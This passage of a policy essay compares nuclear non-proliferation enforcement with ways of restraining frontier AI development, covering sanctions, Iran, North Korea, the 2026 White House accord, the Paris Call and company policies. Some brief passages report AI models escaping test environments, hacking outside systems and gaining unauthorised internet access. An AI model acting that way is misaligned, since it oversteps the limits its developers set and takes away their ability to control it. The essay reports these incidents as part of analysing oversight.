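Iran's case shows how much depends on the Security Council's permanent members. After the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, they agreed on a series of sanctions. On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran again. Because Russia and China voted against, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered action by the Council unlikely. The Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) said the referral seemed largely symbolic because of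 the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, but none could block the sanctions from returning if it failed. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognize them. An AI agreement could copy the procedure, but it would still need the great powers to apply the penalty.

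### The threat of sanctions

Because UN sanctions are so uncertain, the United States has often threatened its own. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that counting only the sanctions it actually imposed, which makes their record look poor, misses their main effect. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of US sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

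In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to halt weapons programs already under way, but that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting programs. The threat worked on states that depended on the United States for trade or protection. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had less to lose.

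Suppose 20 states would each gain 10 units of benefit from having a nuclear weapon. Sanctions would take away 15 units from each of the 16 states that depend on the United States and 3 from each of the other four. If all 20 believe the threat of sanctions, the 16 dependent states never start a weapons program. The other four start one and continue under sanctions. Someone who counts only imposed sanctions sees four failures in four attempts, although the threat prevented 16 programs.

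According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, written around the time of Miller's 2014 article, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since. American sanctions may explain the decline, but so may the NPT, which gained most of its members over the same decades, and suppliers' tighter export controls. Miller's best evidence for the effect of sanctions is the difference between dependent and independent states, since a general change in attitudes or technology would not obviously have affected dependent states more. But he acknowledges that dependent states may also have been more open to American ideas about nuclear weapons, which makes the effect of the threat harder to isolate.

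Sanctions can sometimes stop a nuclear program that has already begun. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that this can happen when a government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. The United States also has to be willing to follow through. In 1979 it cut aid to Pakistan over the country's nuclear program, but it resumed the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help. Bell et al. (2023) count a deal to keep Pakistan's arsenal out of public view as an achievement of US policy, though that is a much more modest aim than stopping Pakistan from building one.

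### Protection with conditions

American protection is probably the most valuable reward the United States has offered for nuclear restraint. A state that can rely on a nuclear ally has less need for a bomb of its own. But Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50*, a review of Gene Gerzhoy's work, that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had American troops or nuclear weapons on their territory.

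*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) uses a detailed study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969 to explain how a protector can keep an ally from building nuclear weapons. An ally can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it wants both the protection and a bomb. The protector therefore has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb, and convince the ally that the protection will continue if it doesn't.

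Suppose protection is worth 12 to an ally, a bomb without protection is worth 10, and both together are worth 16.

- If the ally can build a bomb and keep the protection, it gains 4 by building.
- If it is certain to lose the protection by building, it gets 12 by complying and 10 by building, so it complies.
- If it sees only a 60 percent chance that the protector would really leave, building is worth 12.4 on average, so it builds.
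- If it is certain to lose the protection by building, but sees only an 80 percent chance that the protection will last even if it complies, complying is worth 9.6 and building is worth 10, so it builds.

A protector can offer a security guarantee as a selective incentive, or threaten to withdraw it to coerce an ally. The guarantee can also be more effective than a cash reward because it reduces the ally's reason for wanting a bomb.

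West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its soil and still wanted nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy concludes that it gave up that goal only because of American threats and assurances. Miller finds the evidence convincing but asks how much assurance is enough. When President Johnson abandoned plans for a NATO nuclear force under shared control, West German leaders became interested in nuclear weapons again.

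### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but still planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. US officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship between the two countries, including military support and financing for a power reactor. South Korea canceled the plant in January 1976.

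The threat was believable because the United States could carry it out without using force, and South Korea faced a hostile neighbor to the north. But when President Carter announced plans to withdraw the remaining ground troops, some South Korean officials and politicians argued again for a bomb. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Polls still regularly find that most South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons, so the guarantee has not permanently ended interest in a bomb.

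Taiwan began its program after China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States, which supplied Taiwan's arms and reactor fuel, made it stop sensitive work in the late 1970s, but the program continued in secret. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor that could have produced its plutonium. Pressure worked again once the United States knew about the cheating, which it discovered through a spy as well as through inspections.

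### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice with one day left.

President Clinton's administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korea could shell Seoul. In 1994 it instead made a deal with North Korea, which froze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and a promise of two civil reactors. The inducement worked for about eight years, during which inspectors confirmed the freeze. But the promised reactors were years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb.

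The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT and claimed it had to wait only the one day remaining in the notice period it began in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and had tested five more by the end of 2017, despite increasingly severe UN sanctions. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose. Most of its trade was with China, which disliked North Korea's nuclear weapons but did not want its government to collapse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries could treat a state that develops dangerous AI. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite harsh sanctions, which would be a very poor precedent if a single successful AI project could endanger everyone.

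### Bombing nuclear facilities

When sanctions fail, a rival may consider an attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers cases through 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. Attackers were willing to accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough.

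The study explains when states attack but doesn't assess whether attacks work. It suggests that a government's fear of being bombed depends on who its enemies are as well as what it builds. If the same is true of AI, a hostile state might expect an attack even if it follows the rules, while a friendly one might expect to break them without being punished.

Attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program, although it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. By contrast, Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) compares tools against proliferation by their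 chances of success and by the unintended dangers they might create.

### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. Years of disputes followed the discovery of secret nuclear sites in 2002. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed in 2007 on a plan to settle the open questions, but the Agency did not deliver its final assessment of possible past weapons work until December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

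By then Iran had made a deal with the United States and five other powers. In return for sanctions relief, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent considered weapons grade, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

Inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. Miller (2019) recommends that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, so that states have a reason to comply. Another difficulty, according to an ISSF review of his later work, is that an American president may be tempted to abandon a commitment made by a president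 of the other party.

On June 12, 2025, the Agency's Board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of its uranium.

| | Before the attacks of June 2025 | November 2026 |
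|---|---|---|
| **Uranium enriched to 60 percent** | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| **Plants at Natanz and Fordow** | Operating under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| **New plant at Isfahan** | Declared, with a first inspection planned for June 13 | Exact location and condition unknown to inspectors |

Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, and the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iranian officials said after the attacks that the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot check this.

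American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran retaliated against Israel and American bases and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They reached a ceasefire in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but they made too little progress, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

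Under the draft terms described in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Each side could therefore have reversed its concession if the other cheated, though Iran would have needed working enrichment plants to do so. By September the two were exchanging strikes again. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week and that Iran had hit American targets in Jordan.

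Iran has let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the bombed ones. In November 2026 the Agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Agency had also seen regular traffic near the tunnels where Iran is thought to store its most highly enriched uranium. Trump said that month that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On December 5 Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if the United States was serious. Iran is not known to have built a weapon.

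The attacks probably delayed an Iranian bomb, since Iran lost its main enrichment plants. But they may also have made its leaders more eager to build one, and they gave Iran a new reason to keep inspectors out: inspectors who found the surviving uranium could reveal where to strike next. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran has offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider agreement, so the United States would now have to bargain for access.

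### States without a protector

Pressure worked best on governments that relied on the United States for their defense. Neither the United States nor China, which has its own nuclear weapons, relies on another country in that way. In the example of the protected ally, a state with no protection to lose would gain 10 from building a bomb and nothing from abstaining, so it builds. China and the United States could still cut off trade with each other, but each can veto UN sanctions against itself.

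Non-proliferation is better evidence about how the United States and China might treat other countries. A state that depends on the United States for its defense, or on either power for chips and trade, would have much to lose by starting a forbidden AI project. South Korea and Taiwan are in this position and also make much of the world's most advanced AI hardware. However, threats would be less reliable if each power protected its own friends, as the United States did when it needed Pakistan's help and China did when it feared a collapse in North Korea.

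The NPT also required much less of the great powers than an AI halt would. It let the five recognized nuclear states keep their weapons, and their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline or inspections. A treaty that stopped frontier AI everywhere would require the United States and China to accept the kind of restraint that the NPT imposes only on states without nuclear weapons.

China has resisted this kind of pressure once. The Soviet Union, its protector and nuclear supplier in the 1950s, refused in 1959 to hand over a sample bomb and withdrew its experts the following year. The United States maintained a trade embargo against China and considered attacking its nuclear facilities. China was then one of the poorest countries in the world and had just suffered a catastrophic famine, but it tested its first bomb in October 1964.

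## What binds AI companies and their governments

Neither the United States nor China can safely force the other to slow down AI development, but each can fine a company on its own territory, seize its chips or imprison its executives. Similarly, no foreign power could make China abandon its nuclear weapons program, but the Chinese government could have ended it with an order. Governments should therefore find it easier to restrain their own companies than each other, yet the United States still relies mostly on voluntary promises from its companies.

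### Why companies cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes AI safety as a collective-action problem among companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They wrote that in most industries, companies make their products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators set rules. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

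Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but customers, courts and regulators keep them from neglecting safety to save time. Where those pressures are weak, a company that cuts its safety work gains on its rivals, which then have a reason to do the same. The companies can all end up in roughly their old positions, with more dangerous products.

Suppose a company gains 2 by being careless rather than careful, whatever its rival does, just as a state did by racing in the ten-state example. If fines, lawsuits or lost customers cost a careless company more than 2 on average, each company does better by being careful.

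Askell and colleagues deliberately considered a pessimistic case, in which companies care only about profit and gain at least a moderate advantage by being first. They found it implausible that profit was the only motive, and pointed out that many employees care about the effects of what they build.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

A company's expected loss from breaking a commitment is the chance of being caught multiplied by what it loses when caught. If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of catching a careless company in the example, the company has to lose more than 4 when caught to be deterred. If the chance is only 10 percent, it has to lose more than 20. A commitment has no effect if nobody checks it or if the company loses nothing when caught.

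Older industries provide some evidence that self-regulation works better when it is backed by penalties. American nuclear plant operators and chemical companies both set up programs to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the nuclear program more successful, and suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The chemical program, Responsible Care, had no such arrangement. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in 2000 and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

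### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments. The companies promised four layers of controls, and on December 3 they agreed with officials on dates for putting them in place.

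| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and keep it from entering other computer systems | A plan by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| An outside auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board | "Will aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

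The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, since anyone can ask in January whether it has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the minimum standards.

The accord is stronger on verification than on the consequences of a breach. An outside auditor can find problems that a company's own staff missed or preferred to ignore. However, each company hires its own auditor, writes its own standards, and has the auditor report to a committee of its own board. According to the accord's text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, so a company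 with weak standards could pass.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored it would lose some goodwill and might prompt Congress to turn the measures into law, which the signatories acknowledged may eventually make sense. The company could also face lawsuits if it misled customers or investors about its safety work, a risk that will matter more to Anthropic once it sells shares to the public. But the commitments concern how a company manages its models and don't limit how powerful those models can be or how fast the company develops them.

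Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

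A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models, which supports a June 2 executive order, is also voluntary. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Trump in September to publish the framework for these reviews. While it remains confidential, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or whether a company has done what they asked.

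### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

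Shared alerts could be useful, because a company that learns how a rival's model escaped can look for the same weakness in its own. The promise to test is weaker than the one in the White House accord, since a company can refuse any test it considers inappropriate. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris Call would add a real penalty, but only if someone first defined what counts as a breach.

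### Company policies and pauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that calls for stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes sense for a company that fears being overtaken, but it lets a less careful developer lower its rivals' standards.

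An earlier promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, went further. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company committed to stop competing with that project and start helping it. If rivals could rely on that, they would have less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and no rival could make it keep the promise.

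A company can invite an outsider to check its claims. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its judgment that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Five days after METR published its own estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's work may not have prompted the announcement. The episode shows that an outsider with good access can publicly contradict a company, but Anthropic controlled that access and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

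Internal checks are easier to override. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also have dismissed warnings from an internal team like the one the accord requires, unless the board supported that team.

OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls added afterward, including a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

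These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop frontier training for a short time without a treaty. They are weaker evidence about whether it would stop for the sake of others. OpenAI had lost control of what its model could reach, so it had its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits. In Olson's terms, it may have benefited enough to stop even if it bore the whole burden alone. The second pause also lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

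Investors make a longer voluntary pause harder. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman had said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both companies were trying to reassure people about safety while raising money on the expectation of rapid progress.

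### Asking for a law

If each company would prefer a slower race but would fall behind by slowing down alone, some of them will probably ask the government to restrain them all. Microsoft did this for facial recognition in 2018, when it called for rules that would require every company to invest in safeguards. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers made a similar appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

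The letter binds nobody, but its signatories have some power over their employers, because a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. Pressure also comes from outside the industry, including from Team Human, a public movement that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as demanding an international agreement to slow down AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

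This plan is much stronger than the White House accord at both detecting and deterring violations. Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice a breach early, and a government that blocked a training run would deny the company what it hoped to gain by cheating. The proposed wait is also one of the few current proposals from a developer that would directly slow the race.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to benefit itself at its competitors' expense. Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new company can't, and a rule that slows every developer could keep the current leaders ahead. But a company that sincerely wanted to escape the collective-action problem would also ask for a rule that covered its rivals, so Amodei's support for a law is not evidence of bad faith.

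The details of a law would be more informative than its supporters' motives. A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would spare small companies, and Anthropic would have a harder time influencing evaluators chosen by the government than ones it chose itself. The proposed wait would probably set back the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models to use for research. But a license that only existing developers could realistically obtain would support Sacks's view.

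### Congress, California and Brussels

A Senate proposal from September would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

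Individual senators had no more success. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

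The president's opposition is a larger obstacle to a bill than a blocked request for unanimous consent, which doesn't show that most senators oppose the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress while Trump remained against regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

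The administration has pressured a developer for other reasons. The National (2026) reported in June that the White House had taken a "regulatory approach" to Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology. A government can use its power over a company to press for less caution as well as to compel more.

California has gone further than Congress with a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary policies some legal force, though a company may still rewrite its policy if it publishes and explains the change. Even the maximum penalty is tiny for the largest developers, at less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation.

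The European Union's AI Act has a stronger penalty. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. The European Union is a supranational authority for its members, so such an authority can bind AI companies in at least this case. But it has power over American and Chinese developers because they want to sell in Europe. It has much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own research, and none over a military project in the United States or China.

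### How much a lead allows

Many opponents of domestic limits fear that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead and how quickly a rule would use it up. Finke put Chinese models about seven months behind. Having to observe Amodei's proposed wait several times could use up that lead if American companies made no progress while waiting and Chinese companies never slowed down.

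| Number of waits | American lead if each wait lasts 60 days | American lead if each wait lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| One | 5 months | 4 months |
| Two | 3 months | 1 month |
| Three | 1 month | 2 months behind |

This probably overstates the loss. A developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. If that let it progress at half speed, three waits of 90 days would leave a lead of two and a half months. Chinese companies also learn from American discoveries, and would have fewer new ones to copy during the wait. But the seven-month lead is only an estimate, and theft could shorten it without anyone noticing.

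A single delay therefore looks tolerable, but a long series of delays doesn't unless China slows down too. Domestic law could give safety researchers a few more months, but it could not sustain the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

The leading American AI company may be seven months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American developer, so it could lose its position to a domestic rival if it paused voluntarily. A law that made all American developers wait would let the country use its lead over China without that risk. Askell and colleagues also expected close competition to make cooperation harder.

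One warning in 2019 was that national rules might lead AI companies to move abroad. That threat is weaker now for frontier developers, because they depend on enormous data centers and US export controls give the government a say over where the best American chips go. A company could still move some of its researchers or train smaller models elsewhere.

### What the two governments have promised each other

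The governments' commitments to each other are even weaker. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Unless the two governments specify both, either could stay silent about an escaped model without breaking any clear promise.

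The trade promises from the same summit were much more specific than the reported AI terms. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the White House announced China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides kept working to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Customs officials can measure coal shipments, and the United States can respond with tariffs if the coal doesn't arrive. The reported AI terms include no limit on training, no right to inspect a data center and no penalty.

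Governments found it useful to talk about nuclear incidents before they could cap their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A channel for AI incidents could develop the same way. In the meantime, it could keep a government hit by a cyberattack from rogue AI agents from mistakenly blaming its rival.

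The channel would be little more than a telephone line without a list of events that each government must report, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and a deadline for reporting them. Each government could then check the other's reports against its own intelligence. Even this would only reveal accidents, and would not stop either country from building more powerful systems.

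In September, the plan was for the AI dialogue to meet by November, and for Trump and Xi to meet that November at a summit in Shenzhen. The declaration they released there with Putin was about nuclear war, and the reported talks on AI in nuclear arsenals would not address the race between AI developers.

Chinese officials treat Xi's speeches as guidance, so his July 2026 speech on global AI governance can influence what regulators and companies do inside China. But it gives other governments no right to check anything, and Xi can change course without breaking an agreement. The United States has openly opposed global rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the US delegation's remarks in February. Guterres's call for a global framework has not changed either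 government's legal obligations.

### Could outsiders check Chinese companies?

The Chinese government has shown that it can discipline its largest technology companies. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba, now one of China's leading AI developers, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. If the government ordered Alibaba to stop a training run, the company would have little hope of resisting in court.

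China also regulates AI models directly. Under rules that took effect in 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can demand details of the training data and how the system works. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, but foreigners can't see how thoroughly officials tested them. Much of the testing concerns political content rather than the danger of losing control of AI.

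The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A secret project to build superintelligence would be exempt, at least until its developer released something. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can test the released models. But this reveals nothing about any stronger model a company has kept private.

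The chemical industry offers a better precedent for outside checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and includes China and the United States. Under it, each government makes its chemical companies declare certain plants and materials, and international inspectors visit commercial plants to check the declarations. China has accepted these inspections for decades, so its government can require private companies to admit foreign inspectors. Members may also demand an inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, though none is known to have done so.

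An AI version could divide the work the same way. Chinese regulators would require companies to declare their data centers and large training runs, and would punish those that lied. Inspectors would check a sample of the declarations against power records, chip deliveries and machine activity. This would work best against a company hiding something from its own government. If the government was helping to hide a project, its regulators would have no reason to report it, and other countries would depend on the inspectors' access and their own spies. Inspectors could also learn an AI company's training methods, which may be worth far more to a rival than anything they are likely to learn at a chemical plant.

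China would have similar difficulty checking American companies. Under the White House accord, auditors report to the companies' own boards, and the federal review process is confidential. Even if every American developer kept its promises, Chinese officials would have few ways to confirm it. An easy first step would be to publish the audit standards and a summary of each result, which would at least show China whether the companies had accepted any limit on what they build.
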